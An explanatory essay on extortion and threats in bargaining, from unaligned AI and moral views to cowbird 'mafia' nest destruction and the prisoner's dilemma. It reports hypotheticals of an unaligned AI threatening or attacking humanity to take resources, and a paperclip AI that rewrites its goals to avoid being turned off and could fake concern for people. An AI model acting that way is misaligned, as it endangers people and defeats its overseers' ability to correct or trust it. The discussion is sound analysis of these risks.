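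A threat to seize the world could be worse for humans than a threat to destroy it. Suppose the AI could kill everyone and take over what was left, losing 5 per cent of the world's resources in the process. If talks failed, it would have 95 per cent and humans would have nothing, so Nash's method would give it 97.5 per cent. That would be much closer to conquest than to extortion, since the AI would do better by attacking than by leaving people alone.

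The weakness comes from depending on living people, whatever they value, so an AI that served a cruel dictator would be just as exposed as one that served a saint. An AI with a fixed goal that it could pursue by itself would be safer, but to give it one, people would have to decide what they wanted before they had worked it out. A rival could also manipulate the person an AI serves instead of making threats.

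Christiano adds that the asymmetry might be reversed. Values held by machines depend on a lot of complex infrastructure, which may be easier or harder to damage than the ecosystems people need. He thinks storing people safely and reviving them later would be workable as a last resort. Most people would be very unhappy with a world where that was necessary, but he thinks it almost certainly won't be.

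### Recklessness

Some agents might gain influence without threatening anyone, by taking risks with the world. Christiano argues that agents who don't care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous strategies that more cautious agents can't copy. They can also make commitments that help them in bargaining but risk sacrificing part of the universe. An agent who minds losing the world less can more easily promise to destroy it.

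Even an agent that cares a great deal about its own share may be reckless if that share is small. Suppose a new technology would give its user one more percentage point of the world's resources, with a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything. A group with one per cent would expect to end up with 1.8 per cent, so it would gain on average by taking the gamble. If the 99 per cent majority acted together and used the technology, its expected share would fall from 99 to 90 per cent. If the majority split into 99 groups and each independently took such a gamble, the world's chance of surviving them all would be about 1 in 34,000.

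Finnveden describes this as a public goods problem. Small groups have less reason to help keep the risk of extinction low, but they benefit as much as anyone when larger groups do so. They may therefore end up with more than their share by leaving the work to others.

Dai suggests that moral scruples could stop a majority from copying a strategy in the same way. The best way for an unaligned AI to gain resources might involve running many computer processes that suffer, or the AI might add the suffering on purpose so that others wouldn't copy it. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure whether the deliberate version was possible. Neither version is extortion, because the AI would make no demand, but both would give callous agents an advantage over compassionate ones.

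### How serious the problem is

Christiano has no strong view about how serious value-sensitive bargaining is, though he can imagine it being a big deal. He considers recklessness a smaller problem, because it seems much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Dai objected that Christiano hadn't listed people who might try to kill everyone as a separate concern. Christiano still ends the post by treating the strategy-stealing assumption as mostly true. In a later poll, 23 readers estimated the probability that the assumption was a good enough approximation to act on. Eighteen put it below 50 per cent, and the median was 28 per cent. But the readers chose to take part, and they were judging all eleven possible failures, most of which have little to do with threats.

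The majority might not need to copy the minority. Rohin Shah, summarising the post, notes that humans could do better by coordinating to shut down unaligned AIs. With 99 per cent of the resources, they would have a good chance of stopping a minority from building the means to destroy the world, if they found out in time. Once the minority had those means, trying to stop it could trigger the destruction. Shah also doubts that humans would ever be in this position, because if they deployed AIs without having solved alignment, he would expect the unaligned AIs to end up with most of the resources.

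Later work has shifted some attention away from destruction. In a 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values have inherent disadvantages in competition. According to a summary of the talk, he considers failures of strategy-stealing a deeper problem than negative-sum dynamics, in which conflict shrinks the total. His main worry is "locust-like" values that pursue growth and power for their own sake. Agents with those values would be poorly placed to threaten to destroy the world, because they would lose everything they wanted to consume. Competition for growth and threats of destruction therefore favour different values.

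Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) puts more weight on threats. Threats might be quite hard to prevent, and if nobody prevents them, the future could easily lose much of its value or even end up worse than nothing. If talks like those between the X-agents and the Y-agents had even a one per cent chance of ending in destruction, the expected loss would equal everything the Y-agents owned at the start.

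## The threat to cause suffering: which values are most exposed

A threat to destroy the world is limited because the majority can't lose more than everything it has, but Alice's threat to mistreat animals has no such limit. She can buy her own animals, mistreat them, and keep buying more for as long as her money lasts, all without access to anything Bob owns.

Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, whose Forethought essay this example comes from, compare this threat with three others. Alice could threaten to destroy something Bob values, to stop doing something he values, or to refuse him something she could easily produce. They worry less about these, because Alice can generally get more leverage with the same resources by threatening to cause a specific harm. One likely reason is that Bob can guard what he already has. Another is that Alice can't destroy more than exists,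 or withhold more than she would otherwise have provided. The law partly offsets the difference today, since threatening violence is often a crime in itself, while people have far fewer legal remedies against someone who threatens to withhold a large benefit.

### What different people can lose

In one example, C and K each hold 50 units of resources, and C threatens K with a harm. Under Nash's rule, C gains half the difference between what K would pay to avoid the harm and what C would spend to cause it, so C's gain depends heavily on what K values.

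Classical utilitarians want as much pleasure as possible, net of pain, and count the two equally. According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman coined that word in 2012 for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and called the equivalent for pain "dolorium". Shulman argued that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient to produce. If he is right, and K can make hedonium as efficiently as C can make dolorium, K would give up only one unit of resources to stop C from using one to make dolorium. K's exposure is then 1, which makes the threat useless.

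Simon Knutsson replies that hardware for producing pain might still be cheaper or easier to build. If dolorium cost half as much as hedonium, K's exposure would be 2, and C could gain 25 units by threatening to spend everything it had. K would also be more exposed if it had no efficient way to make hedonium. Bob could count pleasure and pain equally and still have an exposure of 20 if one of Alice's dollars caused twenty times as much suffering as one of his could relieve or outweigh.

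If K wants only to minimise suffering, a threat to destroy a happy world wouldn't work, because K doesn't value happiness. A threat to create suffering might work extremely well, but not while K can prevent as much suffering elsewhere for less than the threatener demands. Once most other suffering is gone, K has nothing else to spend its money on and would hand over all of it. Suffering-minimisers are therefore easiest to exploit in a world that is otherwise going well.

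K might then attract several extorters. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a "threat auction", in which extorters outbid one another with ever larger threats against the same victim. K couldn't meet all their demands, so some would probably carry out their threats. The essay tentatively suggests that such auctions wouldn't work well, because a victim who faces many demands has more reason to refuse them all.

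On some views, goods stop adding value beyond a certain point but bads never stop subtracting it. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a companion essay, covers views with such limits as well as views without them. Suppose K needs only 10 of its 50 units to reach the maximum good. What happens to the other 40 depends on the order in which K does the sums:

- If K **counts goods and bads separately**, it applies the cap to the goods and then subtracts the bads. Extra goods can't make up for any harm, so K's spare 40 units are worth nothing to it, and K would hand them over to avoid even a slight harm.
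- If K **counts them jointly**, it subtracts the bads first and then applies the cap. K can use its spare units to produce extra goods that outweigh C's harm, so it can ignore any threat that would do less than 40 units of harm.

In the first case K wouldn't miss the 40 units, and might have sold them to C for a small favour anyway. But C would still gain 40 units of influence.

Most people care chiefly about themselves, their families and their communities. Forethought notes that as people get richer, extra money usually does less for such self-interested aims. A rich person might therefore give up most of their fortune to protect their children but pay very little to protect a million strangers. The harm C can threaten them with is limited to people who already exist. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a slightly broader outlook, held by people who would call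 the future great if their own "neck of the woods" went well and the rest of it contained nothing morally repugnant. The second condition leaves them much more exposed, because C can create something repugnant anywhere.

Finally, K might want only paperclips. Negative paperclips don't exist, so C can't create anything that K considers bad in itself. C can only destroy paperclips, or the factories and materials K would use to make them, so K can lose at most the paperclips it has or could have had.

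The table shows what C would gain under Nash's rule by threatening to spend 10 of its 50 units. Except in the last row, each unit C spends does one unit of harm before K weighs it.

| What K values | What C threatens to do | C's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure minus pain, counted equally | Create pain | 0 |
| Pleasure minus pain, with pain counting 100 times as much | Create pain | 50 |
| Only the absence of pain, with no other pain left to prevent | Create pain | 50 |
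| Good up to a cap that takes 10 units to reach, bads counted separately | Create pain | 40 |
| Good up to a cap that takes 10 units to reach, bads counted jointly | Create pain | 0 |
| K's own community, which needs 10 units | Hurt its members | 40 or more |
| Paperclips, which cost four times as much to make as to destroy | Destroy paperclips | 15 |

How widely K cares makes little difference to how exposed K is to threats. The classical utilitarian, who cares about every creature that can feel, loses nothing, while someone who cares only about their own town loses at least 40 units. The classical utilitarian loses nothing because there is always something else worth buying, and giving in would mean going without it. People who already have enough, or who have nothing left to spend money on, give in much more easily.

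### When threats are carried out

If K refuses to pay, C may carry out the threat. Forethought suggests that groups could make their threats credible by changing their own goals or making binding commitments. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would help people trade even when they don't trust each other. But the same technology could bind an extorter to carry out a threat, and if the victim were equally bound to refuse, the harm would happen.

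Suppose the world has 1,000 units of resources. People use 10 to carry out threats and 990 on whatever a given moral view counts as good. Each unit of resources produces one unit of good or one unit of bad, and the capped views reach their cap at five units of good.

| How the view counts goods and bads | Best possible future | Future with threats carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, bads count equally | 1,000 | 980 |
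| No cap, bads count 100 times as much | 1,000 | −10 |
| Good capped, counted jointly, bads count equally | 5 | 5 |
| Good capped, counted jointly, bads count 100 times as much | 5 | −10 |
| Good capped, counted separately, no limit on bads | 5 | −5 |
| Good capped, counted separately, bads capped at the same level | 5 | 0 |

The first two rows use an example from Forethought in which one per cent of all resources goes to carrying out threats. If bads and goods weigh equally, the future loses two percentage points of its value. If bads weigh a hundred times as much, 10 units of bad count as 1,000 and outweigh all the goods. The same would happen if bads weighed the same as goods but took a hundredth of the resources to produce.

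Forethought reaches similar conclusions in more general terms. If people carry out threats on a small but meaningful scale, a future that achieves most of its possible value is likely only on the third kind of view. It is uncertain on the first kind, but mainly for reasons other than threats. On that view, more resources always make things better, but most resources would probably belong to people who wanted to use them for something else, and two groups that each want as much as possible of different things have little to offer each other in trade.

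The result in the fifth row depends heavily on how low the cap is. If it took 100 units of good to reach the cap, the same threats would leave 90 units of value out of 100. Forethought's pessimism about separate counting therefore assumes that a view's cap is small compared with the resources people spend on threats. That may well be true for the resources of many galaxies, but it is less clear for those of a single planet.

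Nobody knows whether one per cent is a realistic figure. Forethought cites only two earlier works on threats: a research agenda on conflict involving advanced AI and an essay on surrogate goals. Researchers' reluctance to publish on the subject may be sensible, but it means few outsiders can check the estimates.

A reader of Forethought's summary asked whether threats would still be bad on average if there were objective moral facts (moral realism). The reader suggested that more intelligent people should become better at judging how confident to be in their moral views. That might prevent threats that come from moral error, but someone could know that mistreating animals is wrong and threaten to do it anyway. Forethought similarly says that, on some theories, a person can believe stealing is wrong without being any less inclined to steal.

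In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, another reader argued that threats and other obstacles make a near-perfect future so unlikely that people should work on steady improvements instead. Aiming for a near-perfect future and working on steady improvements probably lead to similar advice about threats. Forethought already concludes that people should try hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even if this requires some sacrifice, because most of the moral views it considers are sensitive to them.

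MacAskill's best guess is that the future, if humanity survives, will on average be worth 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. He calls the omission of s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale, "a big caveat". Moorhouse says the series left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they are very unlikely. Executed threats could bring about such a future, so including them would probably lower the estimate.

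### Unwillingness to threaten

Moorhouse and MacAskill's other worry was that people with good values may be less willing to make threats. When C and K can each do the other 40 units of damage by giving up 10 of their own, their threats cancel out, so K would lose 15 units if K alone refused to make one.

But K can avoid this loss without making the first threat, as long as it is willing to retaliate and C knows this. Most people find retaliation easier to justify than extortion. The handicap therefore falls mainly on people who won't retaliate either, such as strict pacifists, and on people whose retaliation would do little damage.

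Willingness to make threats also depends on a person's moral view. A utilitarian might be quite willing to threaten a callous billionaire's fortune if the proceeds would relieve enough suffering, but someone who thinks extortion is wrong regardless of the proceeds would not. Reluctance to threaten comes more from rules about how to treat people than from concern about suffering, and a person can have one without the other.

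Bob's concern for animals does limit the threats he can make. Suppose Dana loves animals as much as he does. Alice could extort money from Dana by threatening to mistreat animals, but Bob couldn't, because carrying out the threat would hurt him as much as her. Sharing values with a potential extorter therefore gives some protection, which Bob lacks against Alice because she shares none of his values. He can still threaten her money, reputation or plans, but she may have much less to lose that way than he has from animal suffering.

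Making threats also has drawbacks for the threatener. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, carrying out a threat can earn respect, as it does for the mafia or a school bully, but it also makes others less cooperative and rules out future trade with the victim. The essay tentatively suggests that the overall effect on the threatener's reputation is usually bad. It also suggests that agents who reason alike may make similar choices. An agent who believed this might avoid extorting others because it would expect them to extort it too. Neither reason requires compassion, so callous agents might also hold back.

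### Callous agents who are easy to threaten

The paperclip maximiser, like the collector who loves only porcelain, cares about nobody and is still easy to threaten. Forethought lists other self-interested aims that people might have in a very rich future, such as collecting galaxies, building more and more shrines to themselves, or owning more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival.

If K wants to have more artworks than C, every artwork C makes hurts K as much as losing one of its own. C can therefore threaten to make more, without touching K's property, and only C's resources limit the harm. If both need the same resources to make an artwork, K's exposure is 1 and C gains nothing by the threat. If C needs only half as much as K, K is as exposed as a utilitarian in a world where producing pain takes half the resources that producing pleasure does.

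Compassion can also bring advantages unrelated to threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that wants only paperclips. (The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.) The AI expects its programmers to turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It later adds the flourishing of humanity, because people it doesn't care about would have good reason to fear it.

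An AI that values paperclips and changes its goals to care about people as well gains their trust, but it also becomes easier to blackmail. Someone could now threaten it by threatening to kill many people, which would not have mattered to it before, as well as by threatening to destroy paperclips. When the AI realises this, it changes its goals again so that it hates giving in. Its concern for people helps it overall only if their trust is worth more to it than the resources it could lose to extortion.

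The story ends with thousands of rival AIs competing at the edge of survival. Each gradually replaces its original goals with ones that make other AIs treat it better, until they all want nearly the same thing. Miller and colleagues don't expect this everywhere. An AI far more powerful than everyone else can keep its original goals, and one with a few strong rivals will probably change only some of them. The argument also requires that others can see at least part of what an agent wants. Otherwise, an AI could gain at least as much by pretending to care about people as by really caring about them.

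This is a different kind of selection from the one in the five-step argument. It favours goals that make others treat an agent well, which might include visible concern for others, a visible taste for revenge, or both. The paper gives no reason to think the surviving goals would be callous, but no reason to think they would be kind either, especially once nobody is left who needs reassurance.

An agent that nobody can hurt is dangerous to everyone else, whatever it wants, because it doesn't have to fear retaliation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that making all future agents vulnerable or risk-averse enough for the prospect of retaliation to deter them from making threats might prevent extortion. People like Bob would then be safer without having to care less themselves, because their rivals would have more to lose.

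### Keeping the worst outcomes out of an AI's goals

Another approach is to build agents that don't recognise the worst threats. *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an Arbital proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, concerns outcomes worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that knew exactly what humans value would also know which outcome they would consider worst. Unless the AI was immune to extortion, that outcome would be the most effective threat against it. If an error reversed the AI's goals, it would try to bring that outcome about.

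Yudkowsky accepts that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to being one that could destroy it. In the same way, a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is close to one that gets −34, and its designers try to prevent that error. But most goals an AI might have would lead it only to kill people. Far fewer would lead it to inflict fates worse than death, so designers should be able to keep well away from such goals.

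His proposal is that early advanced AIs should carry out limited tasks and contain no full description of human values, least of all the parts that say what people would find worse than death. Such an AI would avoid having large effects on the world unless its operators had approved them. It would therefore avoid the worst effects along with the rest, without needing to know which they were. (Yudkowsky also considers a decoy, a harmless event that the AI would treat as the worst thing possible, but expects the AI to remove the simplest version from its goals.)

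This limits how much the AI would concede. It would concede no more to prevent endless torture than to prevent death, so C would gain nothing by threatening torture instead of death. C could still threaten to kill people, and could still make the threat of torture directly to the humans in charge, who do fear it more than death. The proposal would protect them from C only if they couldn't make the AI give in on their behalf.

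An Arbital reader objected that the AI wouldn't care which happened if it had to choose between human extinction and something worse. It also wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die. These failures come from the same indifference that protects the AI from threats, as with the trustee who felt nothing for animals. They seem acceptable in an AI with a narrow task and a human supervisor, but much less so in one that makes decisions about the long-term future.

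Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they dislike, because finding out whether someone values not being in pain requires comparing that with being in pain. Yudkowsky's partial answer was that the people training an AI could label both death and everything worse than death "bad", so that their examples wouldn't teach it the difference. He conceded that an error might still lead the AI to work out the difference.

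## Cowbirds and cuckoos that destroy nests

Most of the bargains described so far are hypothetical. Birds may offer a real case in which one party takes from another by destroying what the other values, and natural selection has had time to shape both sides.

Brood parasites are birds that lay their eggs in the nests of other species, called hosts, which then raise the chicks. The host usually loses some of its own young as a result. The brown-headed cowbird is the most common brood parasite in North America. A few of its hosts, such as the American robin, throw its eggs out, but more than 100 species regularly accept them, even though the eggs often look nothing like their own.

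Biologists have two standard explanations for why hosts accept parasites' eggs. Hosts may not have had time to evolve a defence, or rejecting eggs may do more harm than good, since a host can break its own eggs or remove the wrong one. In 1979, the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested a third, now called the mafia hypothesis, in which the parasite returns to check on its egg and destroys the nest if the host has thrown the egg out. If hosts that accept the egg raise more young than hosts that reject it, natural selection will favour acceptance.

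Guilford and Read objected in 1990 that retaliation takes effort and gains the parasite nothing, because its egg is already lost. Alice has the same problem once Bob has refused to pay.

### Removing the eggs

Researchers can test the hypothesis by removing the parasite's egg themselves. In 1995, Manuel Soler and colleagues removed great spotted cuckoos' eggs from magpies' nests and found that these nests suffered more predation than control nests. In the National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World*, Soler says most of the experimental nests were preyed upon, which astonished his team because they had never seen cuckoos act as predators. Other scientists looked for the same behaviour in great spotted cuckoos in Israel and common cuckoos in Japan, and didn't find it.

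Magpies seem to behave as the hypothesis predicts. *An experimental test of host's life history traits modulation* reports that magpies in southern Spain reject only about 5 per cent of the eggs that cuckoos lay in their nests. But it also notes that young magpies rarely survive to leave a nest they share with cuckoos, so a magpie that accepts the egg doesn't save much.

*Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance* (Hoover and Robinson, 2007) describes a more tightly controlled experiment on prothonotary warblers, small songbirds that nest in holes. Hoover and Robinson had put nest boxes in an Illinois swamp forest, on greased poles to keep out other predators, and over 95 per cent of the nests succeeded, with or without a cowbird egg. In 2002 they removed the cowbird eggs from 50 nests for a separate study, and only 60 per cent of those nests succeeded.

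Over the next four years Hoover and Robinson followed 182 nests, each belonging to a different pair of warblers. They controlled the cowbirds' access by the size of the entrance. Cowbirds could get through a hole 44 millimetres wide but not one of 32 millimetres, which warblers could still use. The table shows how many nests lost most or all of their eggs, and what the two researchers expected if cowbirds only retaliated or only "farmed", meaning that they destroyed nests to make hosts start again.

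| Treatment of the nest | Nests | Destroyed | Expected if cowbirds only farm | Expected if they only retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowbird egg removed, wide hole | 46 | 56% | Moderate | Moderate |
| No cowbird egg laid, wide hole | 72 | 20% | Moderate | Low |
| Cowbird egg left in, wide hole | 32 | 6% | Low | Low |
| Cowbird egg removed, hole then narrowed | 16 | 0% | Low | Low |
| Narrow hole from the start | 16 | 0% | Low | Low |

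The evidence that cowbirds destroyed the nests is indirect but strong. Warblers and small wrens could still get into the boxes with narrow holes, yet none of those nests were destroyed. Cowbirds also left alone 17 nests in boxes with wide holes that warblers started late in the season, after cowbirds had stopped laying in warbler nests.

Hoover and Robinson removed cowbird eggs from some warbler nests, and those warblers raised 60 per cent fewer young per nest than warblers that kept the eggs. The warblers whose cowbird eggs were removed lost many more nests than warblers that had never received one, and those lost more than warblers that kept theirs. They concluded that cowbirds both retaliate when their eggs are removed and "farm" hosts, destroying nests without cowbird eggs so that the hosts build new ones the cowbirds can lay in.

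Part of the gap between the first two groups could have another explanation. Cowbirds had laid in every nest in the first group, so they had found all of them, but they may never have found some of the nests in the second. A cowbird that farmed every nest it knew about except those containing its own egg would also destroy more nests in the first group, without punishing the hosts.

### Farming

A cowbird can use a nest only while the host is laying or has just finished. If it finds one too late, it may do better to destroy the eggs, wait for the host to build another nest and lay in the new one. In Hoover and Robinson's study, cowbirds laid in 85 per cent of the 20 replacement nests that followed a suspected cowbird attack, compared with 36 per cent of 81 other nests from the same period.

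A farming parasite destroys nests that contain none of its eggs, including those of hosts that would have accepted one, so a host gains nothing by being willing to accept. A host can avoid retaliation, however, by keeping the parasite's egg.

A 2015 experiment by Swan and colleagues tested farming directly. They gave captive cowbirds artificial nests that held either freshly laid eggs or well-developed ones. No host had rejected an egg, so the cowbirds could not have been punishing rejection. They punctured or removed the developed eggs more often, as farming predicts, since a cowbird can still lay in a nest with fresh eggs.

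Common cuckoos also help separate the two accounts, because their chicks usually throw all the host's young out of the nest. A host that accepts the egg loses its own young anyway, so it has no reason to give in to retaliation. Zhang, Santema and colleagues (2024), in *Video evidence that cuckoos farm their hosts by ejecting nestlings*, filmed a common cuckoo in north-eastern China throwing seven Daurian redstart nestlings out of their nest in under a minute. Within two days the parents were building another nest about five metres away, and six days after that it contained a cuckoo egg. The researchers couldn't be certain that the same cuckoo laid it, but they had only ever seen one female in that part of the site.

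Zhang and colleagues set three conditions for calling such an attack farming: the parasite destroys the nest, the host builds another, and the parasite lays in it. The latest field report, *Farming Behavior by the Large Hawk‐Cuckoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), documents only the first. It describes filmed attacks on two nests in Yunnan, in south-western China. In one, the cuckoo threw out three chicks in ten seconds and ate none of them, and the mother abandoned the nest. In the other, the cuckoo carried off a chick, which crawled back and survived. Neither nest had held a cuckoo's egg, which rules out retaliation for rejecting one. But the researchers didn't see either pair nest again, so it is unclear whether the cuckoos gained anything.

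### When accepting pays

The field experiments measured what parasites do to nests. Biologists have used mathematical models to work out whether hosts should evolve to accept the eggs, which depends on how accepting, rejecting and renesting affect the hosts' reproductive success.

In a 1998 model by Pagel, Møller and Pomiankowski, hosts can nest twice in a season. Accepting a parasite's egg can be stable if parasites often retaliate, raising a parasite's chick does hosts little harm, and hosts that accept are less likely to have their second nest parasitised. The last condition amounts to a reward for accepting. Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2014), in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, argue that parasites don't need to offer this reward. Magpies, for example, lay only one clutch a season unless something destroys it, so there is usually no second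 nest for a parasite to leave alone.

Their own model measures every loss in host eggs. In their main example, a host lays five eggs and loses one when a parasite visits, because parasites often remove a host's egg when they lay their own. The host loses one more if it raises the parasite's chick, and one more if it has to nest again. A mafia parasite destroys the nest of any host that rejects its egg, then lays in the replacement nest, and destroys that too if the host rejects the second egg. The table shows how many young a host raises.

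| What the host does | If the parasite never retaliates | If the parasite is mafia |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts at once | 3 | 3 |
| Rejects, but accepts after losing a nest | 4 | 2 |
| Always rejects | 4 | 0 |

A host can't tell which kind of parasite has laid the egg. If the chance that it is mafia is p, rejecting the first egg and accepting a later one yields 4 − 2p young on average, so accepting at once is better if p is above one half. In general, if raising the chick loses the host n eggs and renesting loses it r, accepting at once is better if p is above n/(n + r). If renesting lost it three eggs instead of one, p would only have to be above one quarter.

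The parasites' side of the model addresses Guilford and Read's objection. Suppose a parasite that never retaliates can lay 20 eggs a season, but a mafia parasite can lay only 18 because it spends effort watching and destroying nests.

- If every host **accepts at once**, hosts raise 20 eggs for the first parasite and 18 for the second, so retaliation is a waste.
- If every host **always rejects**, neither parasite has any young.
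- If every host **gives in after losing a nest**, the parasite that never retaliates has no young, while hosts raise half of the mafia parasite's eggs, or nine.

Retaliation therefore benefits the parasite only if some hosts change their behaviour in response, because it can help the next egg but can't save the one the host threw out. Earlier models included only hosts that always accepted or always rejected eggs, but real hosts can change their behaviour within a season. Soler and colleagues found in 1999 that magpies did so in response to cuckoos' attacks on their nests.

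It is harder to explain how such a system would begin. Retaliation benefits parasites only if hosts can learn from it, and learning from it benefits hosts only if many parasites already retaliate. Abou Chakra and colleagues suggest that hosts may first have learned to react to attacks for other reasons, such as defending their nests against predators.

Once both behaviours exist, they rise and fall in cycles. When few parasites retaliate, hosts do best to reject the first egg. Retaliation then benefits parasites, so mafia parasites spread. Hosts then do better to accept at once, which makes retaliation unnecessary, and parasites that never retaliate take over again. In the main example, the two sides would be in balance if about 59 per cent of parasites were mafia and 68 per cent of hosts accepted at once, but any small disturbance sets off larger and larger swings. If hosts lost three eggs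 by renesting, only about 33 per cent of parasites would be mafia at the balance point, because hosts with more to lose accept at a lower risk of retaliation.

### The price of starting again

Not every model finds that hosts should give in. In *Mafia or Farmer?* (2014), Hauber finds that rejecting is always at least as good as accepting, whether the parasites farm or retaliate. Suppose parasites lay in half of all nests, and a host raises 60 per cent of its usual brood when it shares its nest with a parasite's chick. A host that rejects the egg and loses its nest builds another, which yields 80 per cent of a usual brood on average, because half the time no parasite lays in it. The host therefore does better by rejecting even if retaliation is certain.

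Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2016), in *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*, attribute the difference to Hauber's assumption that retaliators are no more likely than other parasites to return to the same host. This assumption explains only part of the difference. If a retaliator always returned, the second nest would yield 60 per cent, the same as accepting the first egg. Accepting would be better only if starting again had some other disadvantage for the host, and Hauber's model includes none.

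The 2016 model by Abou Chakra and colleagues adds farming parasites, a loss of fitness for hosts that reject eggs, and hosts that give in after any attack on their nest. Farmers can replace the parasites that never attack nests, but they don't make hosts accept eggs, and the cycles between mafia parasites and the rest continue. Their inference that hosts accept foreign eggs only because of retaliation is too strong even for their own model. If rejecting an egg reduces a host's fitness more than raising the chick does, all the hosts accept and no parasite needs to retaliate.

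The warbler experiment also didn't measure how much a bird loses by starting again, because it counted the young raised per nest, not per season. Warblers whose cowbird eggs were removed raised 40 per cent as many young per nest as those that kept them, but 56 per cent of them lost a nest and could try again. If all the birds that lost a nest tried again, accepted a cowbird egg and raised as many young as the accepters, the rejecters as a group would end the season with 96 per cent as many young as the accepters. On these assumptions, rejecting would be a clear mistake only if late nests did worse or accepters used the extra time to raise a second brood. Hoover and Robinson recognised that they hadn't measured the whole season, but thought rejecters unlikely to catch up because cowbirds laid in most of the replacement nests.

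### Twenty-two years of junco nests

Later evidence suggests that retaliation is far from universal. *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (Turner, Hauber and Reichard, 2022) examined records of dark-eyed juncos, ground-nesting songbirds, at a research station in Virginia between 1990 and 2012. Researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. If cowbirds retaliated, the 116 nests should have done worse than the 46, but they did better, and about as well as the 1,539 nests in which cowbirds hadn't laid.

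The comparison isn't a proper experiment, because the researchers removed eggs without a set plan. Rodents also destroy many junco nests, which could hide a small amount of retaliation. Even among the warblers, Hoover and Robinson found no link between cowbird eggs and nest destruction until they kept other predators out and began removing eggs.

The juncos may also be poor targets for retaliation. Young juncos survived to leave the nest at only five of the 46 nests that kept a cowbird egg, so accepting the egg gained their parents very little. An earlier study of the species, however, found much higher survival. Turner and colleagues also point out that cowbirds reached the area only in the 1960s, and that juncos accepted their eggs until researchers started removing them. Cowbirds there may never have had a reason to retaliate. Retaliation may also be limited to some populations or a few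 individual females.

Hoover and Robinson warned that they didn't know how common the behaviour was. Nest boxes may be easier to find and watch than most hosts' hidden nests. The evidence that at least some parasites retaliate comes mainly from two experiments, and only one of them clearly kept other predators out.

### What selection can change

If parasites often retaliate and hosts lose a lot by starting again, selection favours hosts that accept the parasites' eggs. This resembles the first of the three routes of selection, except that a host loses descendants instead of money. Over generations, selection changes how the birds treat strange eggs, but it doesn't make them care less about their own.

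Selection couldn't make hosts indifferent to their young, however often parasites exploited them, because the parasites threaten reproduction, which is what selection favors. A warbler that didn't mind losing its nest would have no reason to give in to a cowbird, but it would also have no reason to sit on its eggs or feed its chicks, so it would leave fewer descendants than a warbler that gave in every time.

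Some hosts can also make themselves harder to exploit by attacking parasites near their nests. Parents' attacks have stopped cuckoos from emptying the nests of a wood warbler and a European robin. Daurian redstarts don't attack cuckoos, which may make the redstarts easier to farm.

Bob's concern for animals is different, because he doesn't need it to earn money or have children. A closer comparison would be a warbler that also cared about its neighbour's nest, so that a cowbird could make it accept an egg by threatening the neighbour's young. Selection could remove that concern without making the warbler a worse parent, at least if the neighbours were unrelated and did nothing in return. None of the experiments tested anything like this. They are relevant to threats against things that anyone would need to have influence later, such as life, health or savings, and people who care about animals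 are no more exposed to them than people who don't.

The birds also show that an extorter can demand too much. A common cuckoo can't use retaliation to make hosts accept its eggs, because its chick leaves them with no young of their own. Hosts can lose young whether they accept or refuse, so a parasite has to leave them with more young than they would have after refusing. Alice, by contrast, can demand nearly all of Bob's $10,000 because he would give up all his money to protect the animals.

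### How parasites differ from extorters

Cowbirds don't make threats in the sense used so far. They declare nothing, and a host has to lose a nest to learn that a parasite retaliates. Destroying the nest may also benefit the cowbird directly, since the host usually builds another in which the cowbird can lay. Cowbirds destroyed a fifth of the accessible warbler nests in which no cowbird had laid, so they have reasons to do it even when no host has rejected an egg. In this respect a cowbird is more like a farmer who keeps hens in cages for profit than like Alice, who would lose $500 by carrying out her threat.

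The experiments also don't show that warblers accept cowbird eggs because their ancestors suffered for rejecting them. The warblers didn't throw out any cowbird eggs, and researchers removed eggs instead. That can show how cowbirds respond to a missing egg, but not why warblers accept the eggs. Warblers may never have evolved the ability to recognise a foreign egg, in which case cowbirds aren't extorting acceptance from them by destroying nests.

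If every host always rejected foreign eggs, parasites would gain nothing by retaliating, but constant rejection can't spread in Abou Chakra and colleagues' 2014 model. A host that gives in after losing one nest always does at least as well as one that never gives in, and does better if there are any mafia parasites. The model's parasites also don't learn. If a host keeps refusing, they keep destroying its nests for the rest of the season. A reputation for refusing therefore can't protect the host, whereas a human extorter who learns that someone never pays can look for another victim.

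## Extortionate strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Researchers often use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study cooperation. In this game, one player can stick to a rule that takes most of the gains from cooperation, and the other player's best reply is still to cooperate.

In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Over many rounds, players can respond to earlier rounds, and the simplest strategies depend only on the previous one. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. Tit-for-tat players copy the other player's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift players repeat their own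 last move if it earned them 3 or 5, and switch if it earned them 0 or 1.

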